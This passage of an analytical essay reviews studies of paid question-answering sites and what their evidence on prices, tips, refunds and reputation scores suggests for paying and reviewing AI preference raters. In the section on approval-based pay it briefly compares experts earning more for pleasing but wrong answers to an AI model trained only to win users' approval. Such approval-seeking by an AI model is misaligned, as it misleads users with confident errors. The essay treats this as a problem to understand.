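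Higher rewards came with longer answers on Mahalo. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale and found coefficients of 0.22 for rewards of $2 or $3 and 0.25 for larger ones, both compared with $1. They describe this as answers that were 22 to 25 percent longer "on the logged length". But according to a footnote, the logarithms are base 10, so a coefficient of 0.22 means multiplying length by 10 to the power 0.22, or 1.66. The answers would then be about 66 and 78 percent longer. With natural logarithms, the increases would be 25 and 28 percent. The margin of error is wide in either case. At base 10, the increase for a $2 or $3 reward could be as little as 11 percent or as much as 149 percent.

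Questions with rewards above $3 attracted 1.25 times as many answers as $1 questions, and 1.33 times as many from answerers whose average rating was above the median. Rewards of $2 or $3 had no such effect. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the larger rewards stood out because 80 percent of paid questions offered between $1 and $3.

Hsieh and colleagues found no significant improvement in the best answer when the reward was larger. Askers were 8 to 13 percentage points more likely to rate it at least "good", but this difference could easily be due to chance. For rewards above $3, the data are consistent with anything from a halving of the odds of a good rating to a near quadrupling. The researchers also consider the asker's rating a weak measure of quality, partly because people who have paid more may expect more.

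Getting more answers with no visible gain in the best one is roughly what one should expect. If the quality of individual answers follows a bell curve and the asker picks the best, the best of five answers will be only about 0.13 of a standard deviation better, on average, than the best of four. A sample of 400 questions, each rated good or not, is unlikely to reveal a difference that small.

### Why the studies disagree

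Chen and colleagues suspect that their results conflict with Harper's because the two studies used different judges. Harper's judges were undergraduates majoring in English, who may have mistaken length for quality, while the Michigan judges had trained in finding information. But seven of the sixteen Michigan judges had also majored in English before graduate school, so the two panels differed mainly in the Michigan judges' few extra years of education and their course in reference work.

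The Mahalo results count slightly against this explanation. Askers on Mahalo had no special training, so longer answers should have impressed them too. Higher rewards did bring longer answers there, but the askers' ratings did not clearly rise. A proper test would ask trained and untrained judges to rate the same answers.

Chen and colleagues also point out that Harper's judges scored the official answer together with the free comments under it, whereas the Michigan judges saw only the official answer. Hsieh and colleagues think their own results support this explanation. If a higher reward attracts more good answerers, the whole page may improve even though the best answer does not. They cite an experiment that compared *mimir*, a question answering service with a market, to a similar service without one. In that experiment, paying raised the average quality of answers.

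This explanation fits Mahalo better than Google Answers. Every extra answerer on Mahalo competed for the reward, while the lock on Google Answers kept competitors out and commenters earned nothing. A high price on Google Answers might have drawn more attention to a question and so brought in better comments, but none of these studies shows that it did.

The range of prices seems a more likely explanation. By Google's guide, $3 bought a single link or fact and $10 bought 30 minutes of work, so an asker who moved from one to the other was requesting a different service. The guide put $20 and $30 in the same band. A $10 question may well get a better answer than a $3 one, while paying $30 may well buy nothing more than paying $20. Chen and colleagues' experiment also did not cover the prices most askers paid, because 64 percent of the questions they had downloaded from the archive were priced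 at $10 or less.

Jeon, Kim and Chen (2010) returned to the dispute in *Re-examining price as a predictor of answer quality*. Jan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Payment-Driven Targeted Q&A Systems*, list that paper with Chen's and Hsieh's among those that found no significant effect of payment on answer quality. That makes three papers against one, but the three aren't fully independent, since Chen and Kim worked on two of them. A null result on quality also doesn't show whether the question would have been answered at all for less money.

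### Getting an answer at all

Chen and colleagues do not compare how many questions were answered at each price, but their appendix lists the answered questions by pay scheme. At $30, 23 of 25 questions (92 percent) received a usable answer, compared with 17 of 25 (68 percent) at $20. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. That probability rises to about 14 in 100 if the answer the researchers excluded belonged to the $20 group.

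This is suggestive at best, but it could matter for the quality result. Some of the 23 questions answered at $30 may have expired unanswered at $20. If those questions were less attractive and drew weaker answers, they would lower the average quality at $30 even though nobody was worse off. The comparison of judged quality covers only answered questions, so it leaves out the benefit of getting more questions answered. A researcher who counted an unanswered question as a failure would say that $30 worked better. Harper and colleagues' abstract refers to better "outcomes", and if they counted unanswered questions this way, the two studies might disagree less than they seem to.

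In the archive, the proportion of questions with an answer barely changed with price:

| Price offered | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $5 | 4,570 | 38.2% |
| Over $5, up to $10 | 2,077 | 36.6% |
| Over $10, up to $25 | 2,078 | 36.0% |
| Over $25, up to $100 | 1,380 | 39.0% |
| Over $100, up to $200 | 212 | 45.8% |

Google's guide had given more encouraging figures, with answerers taking 60 percent of the questions at $2 to $5 and most of those at $10 or more. Askers probably offered more for harder questions, so the table does not prove that money was useless. A hard question may have needed a price of $150 to have the same chance of being answered as an easy one at $5.

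The choice of question seems to have mattered more than the price. In the archive, answerers took 35 percent of the questions priced between $20 and $40. In the experiment, they took 76 percent at similar prices, or 72 percent before the assistants reposted some unanswered questions. The researchers had already removed any question that an assistant could not answer within half an hour, while ordinary askers had no such filter.

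Higher rewards also don't always bring in more work when people compete for them. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Taskcn, a Chinese site where people submitted finished work, such as a logo, and the customer paid only the winner. Tasks with higher rewards attracted more views but no more submissions. Contributors may have realized that a larger prize meant more competition. The average task on the site had 65 contributors.

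### Attracting better people

Chen and colleagues' analysis was poorly suited to finding out whether money attracts better answerers. They held the answerer's reputation score constant, so they compared answerers of similar standing at different prices. Suppose a $30 question attracted an excellent answerer who would have ignored it at $20. The asker would get a better answer because of the price, but the analysis would attribute the improvement to the answerer's reputation. The price estimate is therefore closer to the effect of paying the same sort of person more.

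On Mahalo, larger rewards attracted more well-rated answerers, but also more of other answerers. An average paid question had 4.2 answers, of which 3.0, or about 71 percent, came from well-rated answerers. If a larger reward raises the total number of answers by 25 percent and the number from well-rated answerers by 33 percent, the well-rated share rises only to about 76 percent. The asker gets more answers from a similar mix of people and still has to choose among them.

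Price also seems to matter more to some answerers than to others. *The incentive structure in an online information market* divides Google's answerers into frequent and occasional ones. Tips were the leading incentive for both groups, followed by the posted price for occasional answerers and by comments and ratings for frequent ones. The study concludes that money gets people to take part and social rewards keep them there. *How social motivation enhances economic activity and incentives* (2007) also links experts' participation on the site to money and social motives. A higher price may therefore do more to recruit newcomers than to get more out of regulars. But these are patterns in the site's records, and frequent answerers may have received more comments simply because they answered more questions.

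On the Chinese app Fenda, launched in 2016, askers chose who would answer their question and paid that person's fee. Answerers, who included doctors, entrepreneurs, film stars and ordinary users, set their own prices. They replied with a one-minute voice message, and the asker got a refund if it did not arrive within 48 hours. Anyone else could listen for one yuan, about $0.14, which the asker and the answerer split evenly. Fenda kept 10 percent of what users earned.

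Jan and colleagues collected 212,082 answers from the app's first months. Its 4,370 verified experts charged an average of $2.90 and drew 27 listeners per answer, while other users charged $1.00 and drew 5. Experts account for 95 percent of the money in this sample, but that figure is inflated because the researchers built the sample outward from the list of experts. They estimate that the share for the whole service is about 45 percent. Users could pay a few dollars for a pediatrician's advice about the flu, which Google Answers had never promised.

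A high price on Fenda could reflect either expertise or fame, and listeners paid for both in the same way. Its highest earner, a businessman and the son of a Chinese billionaire, charged $500 for one minute and answered 31 questions, mostly about gossip and investment. Each answer drew an average of 9,484 listeners, who brought in another $664.

The money attracted people whom an asker would otherwise have had little chance of reaching, and they usually replied within a day. These figures cover income, speed and participation, so they don't show whether the answers were better. A one-minute limit does at least rule out the kind of padding that Chen and colleagues suspected on Google Answers.

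Experts who could set their own price also had to find out what people would pay. Those who adjusted their prices were more likely to see their income and activity grow, while some celebrities refused to charge less and lost business. A few users manipulated the system, for example by asking many questions to collect the listening fees or by cooperating to make one another look popular. Whale, a similar American app, attracted far less money. By March 2017 its users had posted 9,199 questions, but only 1,114 were paid, for a total of $2,309.

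### Getting more from the same person

A higher posted price may not make a given answerer work harder, because the price is fixed before the work starts, and an answerer who does just enough to avoid a refund earns the same as one who does a superb job. People have more reason to take a $30 question than a $20 one. Once they have taken it, they have little self-interested reason to do more than the minimum, apart from the larger loss if the asker gets a refund, the hope of a tip and concern for their ratings.

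Chen and colleagues expected a higher price to work through reciprocity, meaning that people who feel well treated give something back. In laboratory experiments where one player sets a wage and another then chooses how hard to work, higher wages often bring more effort, even though the worker could take the money and do nothing. Regner (2014) describes the evidence from real markets as mixed. Answerers on Google's site had some reason to feel less grateful than laboratory subjects, because a high price might just mean that the question was hard.

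Some services did not use price to influence effort. Jisiklog, a Korean service that answered questions by text message, paid about $0.08 for every answer. *Analyzing Crowd Workers in Mobile Pay-for-Answer Q&A* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2013) examined 18.9 million of its questions and answers. Answerers had three minutes, with one more on request, and could write no more than 150 bytes, or a sentence or two. Experienced members checked newer members' answers before they were sent. In a survey, 67 percent of the answerers said they did it for pocket money, and 47 percent said it was a fruitful way to spend free time. The service could still get quick answers, but an asker with a difficult question could not offer more for a better one.

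Most AI raters are closer to Jisiklog's answerers than to Google's in that the buyer fixes their pay and their tasks are short. Lee and colleagues also cite a Mechanical Turk experiment by Mason and Watts, in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. This would make sense if pay per task affects whether people take another task more than how carefully they do each one.

By offering higher pay, a company buying preference labels might attract a nurse who would not consider judging medical answers at a lower rate. The company can check her qualifications before hiring her, much as a Fenda user could choose a doctor. But none of these markets provides good evidence that paying the same rater $3 instead of $2 for each comparison would motivate her to check the facts more carefully. She also cannot write more in return for the higher pay, as an answerer on Google's site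 could.

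## Refunds, tips and pay that depends on satisfaction

Google Answers let askers change the answerer's pay after seeing the work, through refunds and tips. JustAnswer, a site where people ask lawyers, doctors, vets and mechanics questions, made the expert's whole fee depend on the customer's rating.

### Refunds

Only 182 of 57,833 answers on Google Answers, about 0.3 percent, ended in a refund. (Regner's paper gives 0.03 percent, which does not match the counts.) After the site introduced tips, an answerer's share of the average fee was $17.84, so refunds cost answerers about 6 cents per answer. Tips brought in about $2.15 per answer. That is more than the $1.37 Edelman found, but his data end in 2003 and include the months before tipping.

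The threat of a refund may have motivated answerers more than 6 cents alone would. Some may have worked harder to keep their public count of refunds at zero. Answerers could also avoid a refund by placating an unhappy asker, and they added a clarification to about 30 percent of answers. But the low refund rate does not show that the answers were right, because askers could miss mistakes.

### A promised tip from a stranger

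In their field experiment, Chen and colleagues promised a $10 tip on top of a $20 price for half of the 100 questions. For 25 of these, any answer would earn the tip. For the other 25, the tip required a good answer, and the research assistants paid it only if they thought the answer deserved at least four stars. The researchers expected the unconditional promise to work better because it showed trust.

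Neither promise had a statistically significant effect on answer length or judged quality, and quality did not differ significantly between the two. As with price, the experiment was too small to rule out large effects in either direction. A $10 promise could have shortened the average answer by about 250 words or lengthened it by about 580. It could have lowered quality by 0.7 of a standard deviation or raised it by 0.5.

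Conditional and unconditional promises of a tip were also more alike than their names suggest. Seventeen questions with a conditional tip received a usable answer, and the assistants paid 17 conditional tips. The condition therefore excluded nobody, except possibly the person who wrote the one answer that the researchers left out of their analysis. Answerers could not have known this in advance, but some unconditional promises, such as a tip for anyone who could answer the question, sounded much like conditional ones.

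Google took no cut of tips, so a promised $10 tip was worth more to an answerer than an extra $10 in the price.

| Offer | Answerer's pay if the asker kept the promise | Usable answers to 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15.00 | 17 |
| $30 | $22.50 | 23 |
| $20 plus $10 for any answer | $25.00 | 18 |
| $20 plus $10 for a good answer | $25.00 | 17 |

The questions with tips were about as popular as the plain $20 questions. If answerers had trusted the promises, these questions should have been about as popular as the $30 ones. A gap as large as that between the tip questions and the $30 questions would occur by chance about 4 times in 100, or 7 times if the excluded answer belonged to a question with a tip. The experiment was not designed to test this comparison, so the gap only suggests that answerers gave the promises little weight.

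Chen and colleagues suggest that answerers may see a tip as a sign that the asker is nice rather than as part of their pay. A simpler explanation seems to be that answerers didn't trust the promise of a tip. Each promise came from a user name with no history, and to the researchers' knowledge, nobody on the site had promised a tip in advance before.

### Who tipped, and why

In Regner's data, which cover 57,651 completed transactions, ordinary askers tipped 23.5 percent of answers once the site allowed it. The average tip was $9.13 and the median was $5. Askers tipped only 6 of the first 1,000 answers, but almost one in five by the following month.

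Among people who asked only one question, 15 percent left a tip, even though they never came back to benefit from it. Regner attributes these tips to reciprocity. Among askers who posted ten or more questions, the tip rate was 35 percent. Regner suggests that the extra 20 percentage points came from people who tipped to build a reputation and get better answers later.

But part of this gap existed before regular askers had any reputation. Regner's figures imply that people who went on to ask more questions tipped for about 25 percent of their first answers, compared with 15 percent for those who never returned. Some may have tipped because they already planned to ask more questions. But a good first answer could also have led people both to tip and to come back, or regular customers may have been more generous.

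Askers who tipped only to get better service later should have stopped tipping once Google announced in November 2006 that Google Answers would close. After the announcement, answerers replied to 68 questions from repeat askers within ten days of posting, and the askers tipped 44 percent of those answers. Of the 68 questions, 26 were the asker's last, and the tip rate on those was still 31 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that a fifth of regular askers tipped only for strategic reasons, but 31 percent of 26 is only eight tips, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent.

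### Did tipping buy more effort?

Regner measures effort as words per dollar, including any clarification, on the assumption that askers pay more for harder questions, which need more words. By this measure, 400 words for $4 show five times as much effort as 2,000 words for $100. At the same price, a padded answer scores higher than a concise one. Measured effort also rises if an asker lowers the price and gets the same answer.

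Tips rose only slightly with answer length. In the simplest of Regner's models, 200 extra words on a $20 question went with a chance of a tip that was about 0.2 percentage points higher. Counting the slightly larger tips as well, the extra words were worth about 4 cents in expected tips. A clarification went with a 6.5-point higher chance of a tip and tips that were $1.73 larger, together worth about a dollar in expected tips. A few extremely long answers to cheap questions may have made the estimate for length too low. Askers who requested clarifications may also have been more engaged, and more inclined to tip anyway. Even so, responding to the asker seems to have paid much better than writing more.

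Regner also asked whether answerers wrote more for askers known to tip. They could find out by searching for the asker's user name and going through past questions, but the site did not display a tip rate next to the name. Comparing an asker who had tipped every previous answer with one who had never tipped, Regner's estimates imply

extra words per dollar = −5.55 + 4.39 × ln(n)

where n is 1 for an asker's first question, 2 for the second, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm, which is the usual choice in such models. The difference is negative for the first three questions and positive from the fourth. By the tenth, the tipper gets about 4.6 more words per dollar, or 91 more words on a $20 question. By the fiftieth, the figure is about 230 words.

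This is the best evidence that tips affected effort, because the tips came before the answers. But it covers a small part of the market, since only 12 percent of answers went to someone asking for at least the tenth time. It also has the weaknesses of words per dollar as a measure of effort. Among answers to these experienced askers, tipped answers averaged $19.04 and the others $20.98. If habitual tippers posted cheaper questions, they would seem to get more effort even from answers of the same length.

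Regner reports that effort, measured in words per dollar, rose after Google introduced tips in October 2002, but this result depends on an adjustment for changes over time. Without the adjustment, effort fell from 56 words per dollar to 52. Answers became 29 percent longer, but the average price of an answered question rose by 60 percent. Words per dollar kept falling in later years, and the adjustment treats that decline as unrelated to tipping. With the adjustment, effort after the change was between 73 and 84 words per dollar, depending on how many questions the asker had already posted.

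Even a clear rise in answer length would not prove that tips caused it. Every asker got the option at the same time, so there was no group without tips to compare with. Google had also stopped paying answerers for refunded answers by October 2002, and it had lengthened the time an answerer could lock a question. Either change could have led to longer answers.

The evidence that tips drew people into the market is stronger than the evidence that they improved the work. *The incentive structure in an online information market*, which covers 523 answerers and about 52,000 answers, found that the expectation of a tip best predicted answerers' participation, though tips made up only about 11 percent of their earnings per answer. Tips may have mattered partly as a sign of thanks. This finding is a correlation and does not show that tips made anyone more careful.

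These results probably conflict less than they appear to. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the askers who promised tips had no record of tipping, and Regner's estimates also show no benefit for askers without a record. Answerers probably responded to a history of tipping rather than to a stranger's promise. Neither study tested this explanation, and the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real effect. A researcher could test the explanation by giving some accounts a long record of tipping, then posting the same questions from those accounts and from new ones.

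An AI company that hires raters month after month is like the regular asker. Raters can learn whether it pays the bonuses it promises, and if it does, they have more reason to believe the next promise.

### JustAnswer and the three-star rule

On Google Answers, an answerer could earn the full fee even if the asker was not satisfied enough to tip. JustAnswer tied the fee itself to satisfaction. In *Get Expert Legal Advice From JustAnswer* (2011), the consumer news site Consumerist disclosed that, under a business deal with JustAnswer, it received a share of the fee customers paid when they accepted an expert's answer.

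By 2019, JustAnswer tied experts' pay to star ratings. Comparably's *justanswer.com FAQs* reproduces JustAnswer's help pages for experts and its contract with them, dated August 8, 2019. Under the contract, experts received the value of a question when the customer rated the answer at least three stars out of five. Ratings above three stars did not increase the fee, and experts received nothing under this rule for ratings below three.

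In some categories, JustAnswer instead placed experts in pay tiers. An expert's tier depended on the share of questions they had answered and the average rating of their answers. Ratings could come from customers or from an independent third party. The contract does not specify who the third parties were or how they judged answers.

JustAnswer softened the three-star rule. If a customer expressed satisfaction but forgot to rate, the expert could wait 72 hours and then ask a moderator to enter a rating. On some questions, experts could claim "immunity" from negative ratings, which suggests that JustAnswer thought some bad ratings were undeserved. But customers could request a refund within 30 days, and JustAnswer deducted it from the expert's earnings.

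Experts could also look up how a customer had rated earlier answers. The record "2/2" meant that the customer had asked two questions and rated both answers positively. On Google Answers, looking up customers' tipping histories may have led answerers to work harder for good tippers. On JustAnswer, the rating records also gave experts a reason to avoid customers who were hard to please, including those who were hard to please because they knew something about the subject.

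Customers may now pay for a subscription instead of buying answers one at a time. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that JustAnswer advertised a joining fee of $1 or $5 but also charged new customers a monthly subscription of $28 to $125, and that it deceived them about this cost. A subscriber pays the same whether or not an answer is any good, but the expert's pay may still depend on approval. *JustAnswer Review 2026*, a guide for would-be experts on the personal finance blog Wallet Hacks, lists as a weakness that the site pays experts only for accepted answers.

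### What experts learned to do for five stars

Much of JustAnswer's advice to experts would improve an answer. In its help pages, the company tells them to restate the question in case they have misunderstood it, and to warn a customer who is about to clean a car's airflow sensor that the wires break easily. It also recommends a smiling photo, work clothes such as a lab coat, and bold headings.

In a conversation JustAnswer presents as a model, a woman asks a doctor about a strange pain in her side. The company praises him for asking questions before answering, listing possible causes in bullet points and sympathizing with her. It suggests he could have used more boldface and defined his terms. It does not mention whether any of the causes he listed was correct. JustAnswer may not have known, and the customer may not have known either when she rated the answer.

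The help page also advised experts on how to sell extra services, such as phone calls or remote computer repair. They should answer thoroughly, then stress how complex the problem is before offering to solve it for an additional fee. The page's example is a 27-step answer for changing an operating system, followed by an offer to do the job for $100. Accepting the offer automatically gave the original answer five stars and released the fee for it. Some customers are no doubt happy to pay, but an expert can also collect both fees by exaggerating the difficulty to sell a service the customer does not need.

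The contract required competent answers and a reasonable standard of care. It let lawyers explain general principles but barred them from advising customers on their own cases, except to tell them to consult a local lawyer. This conflicted directly with what customers wanted. Someone facing eviction on Friday may not want to pay for such an answer, even if it is the only proper one.

There seems to be no controlled evidence on how customers treat correct but unwelcome answers. West's one-star rating for an honest answer is only an anecdote. On ConsumerAffairs' *JustAnswer Reviews*, a customer wrote in 2020 that the service "gave me peace of mind", but a confident wrong answer could have done the same. To measure the effect, a researcher could have experts answer questions with known answers, half of which are good news for the customer and half bad, and compare the ratings.

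### When a pleasing answer pays better

The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose customers approve a correct but unwelcome answer with probability h, and a pleasing but wrong one with probability f. They later discover the mistake and get a refund with probability q. An expert who earns the fee only with approval makes more from the wrong answer if

f × (1 − q) > h

If h is 0.6 and f is 0.9, a $20 fee brings in an average of $12 for the correct answer and $18 for the pleasing but wrong one before refunds. The wrong answer pays better unless customers catch at least a third of the errors. These probabilities are invented, and most experts presumably care about being right. But an honest expert may have spent longer on the research, which would make the pleasing answer even more profitable by comparison.

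This matters more when more of the pay depends on approval. On Google Answers, approval mainly affected the tip, which made up about a tenth of an answerer's earnings. On JustAnswer, under the three-star rule, it determined the whole fee. Approval also determines the whole reward when an AI model is trained only to earn users' approval.

JustAnswer's independent raters could weaken the incentive if they checked the answers, but raters who only read them would tend to approve the same mistakes as the customer. AI companies that review their raters' work have the same problem. A company might ask raters to explain each choice and pay more for explanations that a reviewer finds convincing. A rater can write a convincing explanation without checking the facts, so the explanations could improve without the labels improving.

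## Reputation scores for answerers and for raters

Chen and colleagues found that people with a high average star rating on Google Answers gave better answers, while in the same experiment neither price nor tips had a detectable effect on quality. They concluded that a reputation system is crucial to a market for knowledge. The firms that supply AI raters also score their workers and use the scores to decide who gets more work. A score can help by identifying people who are already careful or by giving people a reason to take more care, and the Google Answers result doesn't show which happened.

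### Better answers from better-rated answerers

Chen and colleagues used an ordered probit, a model that treats the trained judges' scores from 1 to 5 as steps on a continuous scale of quality. Among the 75 answers from the experiment, answerers whose past ratings averaged one star higher wrote answers 1.358 standard deviations better on that scale (standard error 0.670). Adding the 125 archived answers brought the estimate to 0.996 (standard error 0.396). For the archived answers alone, the estimate was 0.742, which could be due to chance.

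Most ratings on the site were close to five, so a full star is a huge difference. For a gap of 0.2 stars, the experiment implies an improvement of about 0.27 standard deviations, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.53. Answerers rated 0.2 stars higher also wrote about 270 more words.

The judges scored the answers blind, so they cannot have favored answerers with good reputations. But the researchers randomized the price of each question, not who answered it. Someone who is good at searching will earn high ratings and answer the next question well, even if she doesn't care about ratings. Someone of average skill who works hard to protect a high score would produce the same data.

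Chen and colleagues favor the second explanation. They saw askers request a particular answerer by name, and other answerers always seemed to respect the request. They also suggest that askers who cannot judge an answer give a well-known answerer the benefit of the doubt. Both would give answerers a reason to protect a good score. Still, a high score earned less on Google Answers than on most markets, because the asker set the price before knowing who would answer, so the price included no premium for reputation, and a well-rated answerer had no priority in locking a question. In an eBay experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, by contrast, buyers paid 8.1 percent more for identical vintage postcards from a seller with a high reputation than from a new one.

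### Practice, staying power and specialization

A high score could also come from practice. For each answer, Edelman counted how many questions the answerer had previously answered. Every ten additional earlier answers were associated with a 0.28 percentage point higher chance of five stars and 2.5 cents more in tips. At that rate, 100 more answers would add about 25 cents, close to a fifth of the average tip in his data.

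The same pattern would appear if weak answerers quit and good ones stayed. To test this, Edelman looked only at each person's first ten answers. People who went on to answer more than ten questions had not received significantly better ratings on those answers than people who stopped. This favors the explanation that answerers learned on the job, though ratings so close to the maximum could easily hide a small difference in early talent.

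Answerers seem to have learned what askers liked. With experience they wrote longer answers and included more links. The change was visible within the first ten answers, even among people who soon gave up. The answers may not have become more accurate, though. In Chen and colleagues' data, 100 more answers went with an estimated change in judged quality of less than 0.05 of a standard deviation. But that estimate holds the reputation score constant, so any learning that raised an answerer's ratings would show up as an effect of reputation.

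Edelman also measured how much answerers specialized by counting how many of Google's ten or so broad subject categories, such as health or computers, appeared in their last ten answers. Among answerers with the same experience, those with one fewer category were 4.8 percentage points more likely to get five stars and received 19 cents more in tips. Yet specialists earned less per hour, apparently because they passed up well-paid questions in other fields. Edelman suggests that Google could have improved its answers by making answerers stay within their fields, which would have pleased askers but hurt answerers.

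An AI company that wants a nurse to judge only medical answers faces the same conflict. If medical work is scarce, she may earn more by also accepting comparisons on tax law, and a high score for her medical labels won't make up the difference unless it brings her more medical work.

### How a score can pay for care

A reputation score motivates people through the work it brings them later. Suppose that extra care on a task costs a worker c in time, raises the chance of a good rating by d, and that a good rating is worth V in future earnings. The extra care pays for itself if

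d × V > c

Suppose checking a claim costs a rater $1 of time and raises the chance of a good rating from 90 to 95 percent. Checking is then worthwhile only if a good rating is worth more than $20. If a reviewer looks at only one label in ten, checking raises the chance by just half a percentage point, so a good rating has to be worth more than $200. The incentive to check therefore weakens quickly when reviewers see little of the work.

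The term d depends on what the reviewer notices. A reviewer who never opens a source cannot tell whether the rater did. Then d is zero for checking sources, so no amount of future work will make checking them worthwhile. V depends on how long the worker expects to stay and on whether future buyers consider the score.

A simple average also becomes harder to move as ratings accumulate. An answerer with nine ratings averaging 4.7 falls to 4.33 after a single one-star rating, while an answerer with 199 ratings and the same average falls only to 4.68. Each answer can therefore affect a newcomer's score much more than a veteran's, unless the site gives recent ratings more weight.

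### When nearly everyone has a high score

Scores lose much of their value if customers give everyone top marks. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden show that average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. In the one marketplace where the researchers had detailed transaction records, much of the rise came from customers who gave higher ratings without being more satisfied. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes 35 to 45 percent or more of the rise to lower standards.

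Filippas and colleagues argue that ratings rise because customers do not want to hurt the person they are rating. How much a rating hurts depends on what other people receive. A four is harmless when most workers have four stars, but it looks like a warning once most have five, so a kind customer who was mildly disappointed gives a five as well. This pushes the average up further and makes a four even more damaging. The researchers point out that ratings are useful because they can do harm, which is also why customers are reluctant to give honest ones.

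According to the 2017 version, the marketplace introduced a new form of feedback that workers and other customers could not see, and customers were candid. When the marketplace suddenly made this feedback public, the scores began to climb.

Inflated scores also change workers' incentives. An answerer with an average of 4.9 can lose a lot and gain almost nothing, so she has good reason to avoid a bad rating, perhaps by placating a difficult asker or skipping a risky question. She has little reason to improve an answer that would already get five stars.

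### Making the customer live with the rating

Customers might rate more honestly if false ratings had bad consequences for them. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Boomerang* on Daemo, an experimental site for small paid tasks. They note that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk often have acceptance rates above 97 percent whatever the quality of their work, partly because buyers who reject work have to deal with complaints.

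Under Boomerang, a buyer rates workers as below, meeting or exceeding expectations. When the buyer posts another task, the workers with the top rating get it first. When their pace of completion drops far enough below its peak, the site opens the task to workers with the middle rating, and later to those with the lowest. A buyer who overrates a poor worker is therefore likely to get that worker again. Workers also rate buyers, and tasks from buyers they rated highly appear at the top of their list. The site gives recent ratings more weight so that people can recover from a bad start.

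To test Boomerang, the researchers asked 35 experienced buyers to rate workers on three tasks, with 21 ratings per buyer. Half of the buyers used Boomerang and half used an ordinary rating form with no consequences. Each buyer then privately picked the best of three workers, ten times, and the researchers checked how well the earlier ratings predicted those choices.

Ratings from the ordinary form correctly predicted an average of 3.9 choices out of ten, compared with 4.6 under Boomerang and 3.3 for guessing. The ordinary ratings were therefore a very poor guide to whom the buyers preferred, and the Boomerang ratings were better but still poor. Boomerang had a more striking effect on generosity, with buyers giving the top rating 8.7 times out of 21, compared with 15.2 on the ordinary form.

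Some of the improvement in prediction may have come from familiarity, because Boomerang made highly rated workers more likely to reappear in later tasks, and buyers may have known them better by the time they made their private choices. A second test, in which 42 Mechanical Turk workers rated buyers, did not have this problem because every worker completed two tasks for each of seven buyers. The number of correct predictions still rose, from 4.5 to 5.6.

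Boomerang also showed workers how often each buyer rejected work from people with ratings like theirs. A test with twelve buyers examined whether this made buyers fairer. Those who knew workers would see their rejection rates made the correct decision on 78 percent of submissions, compared with 66 percent for the others. With so few buyers, the size of that gap is very uncertain.

Workers paid attention to the rates. In a test with 40 workers, the researchers randomly assigned rejection rates to buyers, and 75 percent of the completed tasks went to buyers assigned a rate of 3 percent or less. A strict buyer may therefore get better work from the workers who stay but have trouble finding enough of them. Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no long-term stake in the site, and that a buyer with a single task has little reason to care who gets the next one.

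A vendor could apply the idea to the staff who review raters' work. Most reviewers presumably don't have to rely on the raters whose labels they score. If they did, for example by running their next project with the raters they scored highly, scoring too leniently would hurt their own work.

### Giving people reputation at random

An experiment on Stack Overflow, a free question answering site for programmers, came close to randomizing reputation scores, which nobody did on Google Answers. Jiang (2024), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, followed 12,182 users who had recently posted an answer that other users had not voted down. Between August 2023 and January 2024, Jiang gave about half of them, chosen at random, one anonymous upvote. An upvote adds 10 points to a user's public reputation, and the median user in the study had 51 points.

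Within three weeks, 30.5 percent of the users who received the extra upvote had posted another answer, compared with 26.1 percent of the others. The gap remained four months later, so the upvote did more than speed up answers that people would have written anyway.

The upvoted group's new answers were no better than the other group's. Askers accepted about 12 percent of the new answers in both groups, and other users gave them nearly the same average scores. Answers in the upvoted group were about 5 words shorter, on an average of 164, which could be due to chance. These comparisons include only people who answered again, and the upvote may have drawn in slightly weaker contributors. Jiang therefore also compared each person's new answers with their earlier ones, and found no significant difference between the groups.

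Stack Overflow gives users new powers at certain levels of reputation, such as voting at 15 points and commenting anywhere at 50. An upvote that carried users just past a level raised their chance of answering again by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for users whom it brought close to a new level, a difference that is not statistically significant. If people answered mainly to gain these powers, those who had just passed a level should have slowed down, because the next one was now further off. In a simulation based on the results, Jiang estimates that contributions would fall to 26 percent of their actual level if people stopped valuing reputation for its own sake, but only to 84 percent if they stopped valuing the powers. These estimates depend heavily on the model, unlike the finding that users did not slow down after passing a level.

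The experiment shows that recognition keeps people answering. It is a weaker test of whether scores improve quality, because users received the upvote at random. They could learn from it that people appreciated their work, but not which part to improve. In a better test, researchers would tell one group in advance that trained judges would score their next answers and publish the scores.

Unlike in the Stack Overflow experiment, reputation could bring in money on the Chinese site Zhihu. In May 2016, Zhihu began letting users host live talks and charge for entry. By May 2018 it had hosted about 6,000 talks, with 7 million paying customers. Listeners had to pay before they heard anything, so speakers needed to show they were worth the fee, which they could do by answering questions for free. Researchers at the Hong Kong university HKUST compared 2,240 hosts with 4,467 other users. According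 to the university's summary, hosts wrote more free answers in the short term, and the quality stayed the same. Hosts who contributed more for free could charge more and drew larger audiences.

Free answering was declining across the site at the time, by 32.8 percent among people who never hosted a talk and 18.3 percent among hosts. The researchers call the launch a natural experiment, but users chose whether to become hosts. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching hosts with similar users, but matching cannot account for ambitions that the records don't show. For example, someone who wants to build a career on the site may write more answers and also host a talk because of that ambition.

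Both studies found more answers of about the same quality, and higher pay had a similar effect in several of the markets for answers. An AI company can buy more labels, so it is seldom short of them in the way that a free site is short of answers. Its main worry is how much care raters put into each one.

### How vendors score AI raters

Vendors describe parts of how they score raters on their help pages. Unlike the public stars on Google Answers, a rater's score is usually private and comes from the vendor's reviewers or software. The people who will use the AI model have no say in the score.

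Appen, one of the largest suppliers of labeled data, runs a freelance platform called CrowdGen. In *How do I avoid work rejection and non payment*, CrowdGen tells workers that people review all submissions and that most projects pay only for accepted ones. A rejection costs a worker money immediately, as a refund did on Google Answers. Appen also describes a review tool in which every item starts with a score of 1. Reviewers mark the kinds of error they find, and the tool subtracts a penalty for each one based on its severity.

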